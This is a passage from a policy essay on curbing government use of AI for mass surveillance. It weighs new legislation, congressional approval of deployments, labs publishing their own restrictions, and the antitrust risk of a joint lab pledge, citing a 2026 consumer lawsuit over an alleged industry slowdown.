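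Congress has made less progress on surveillance, where the case for a new law is stronger. According to the Arms Control Association, the committee's text is less specific about domestic surveillance than rival proposals from Democratic senators. The October bill is unlikely to limit such surveillance, because the reporting duties and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors that Vincent (2026) describes in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* would not stop an agency from analysing records it had bought.

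In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, O'Keefe (2026) proposes requiring the executive to get congressional approval before it deploys advanced AI in the functions most open to abuse. Agencies can now do whatever existing law allows unless Congress intervenes, but under this proposal they would have to wait for Congress to approve these deployments. This would suit a slow legislature, but Congress would first have to pass the proposal, and then either the president would have to sign it or Congress would have to override his veto.

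Gantt fears that private red lines make such laws less likely, because voters who feel protected stop asking for protection. Anthropic's experience partly supports him, since its terms attracted little attention while the Pentagon accepted them. But Anthropic's public refusal drew attention to the missing law. That is a reason for a lab to keep its restrictions and to publish them, along with any demand to drop them. Legislation is also an incomplete answer, because an elected majority can pass a repressive statute. If the statute permitted the surveillance but did not require a lab's help, the lab could still decline, but it could no longer argue that the law was out of date.

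### A joint pledge and competition law

The labs could also jointly promise not to sell their systems for mass surveillance. Each would then have less reason to fear losing the contract to a competitor, and if the Pentagon punished one lab, it would need another that had made the same promise. The government could still use open-weight models, so the pledge would not give the labs a complete veto.

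Under American competition law, a company can usually decide by itself what not to sell, but an agreement among competitors to withhold a service may be illegal. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) on behalf of subscribers nationwide. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development and so reduced the value of subscriptions. The alleged coordination was largely public. Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown in an essay published on 12 September, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis each publicly agreed the same day.

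A joint pledge against surveillance would not obviously harm the labs' subscribers, who are not buying surveillance. The government would be the customer with a complaint, and its Justice Department enforces competition law. A good motive might not protect the labs. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington who had jointly refused court-appointed cases until the city paid them more, although they argued that better pay would help poor defendants. The labs could reply that the lawyers wanted money, while the labs would be giving it up, but they would be taking a considerable legal risk.

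Amodei had foreseen the problem with his slowdown and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Altman answered that OpenAI did not need an exemption to begin safety work. Senator Josh Hawley said at a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. A waiver for a surveillance pledge would be even harder to get, because the administration would be helping its suppliers refuse its own requests.

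The plaintiffs say they do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation. By that standard, each lab could adopt the same red line independently and lobby for a law imposing it on everyone. The legal risk begins when a lab tells its competitors that it will keep to the red line as long as they do, which is the assurance a lab would most want from its competitors before turning down a large contract.
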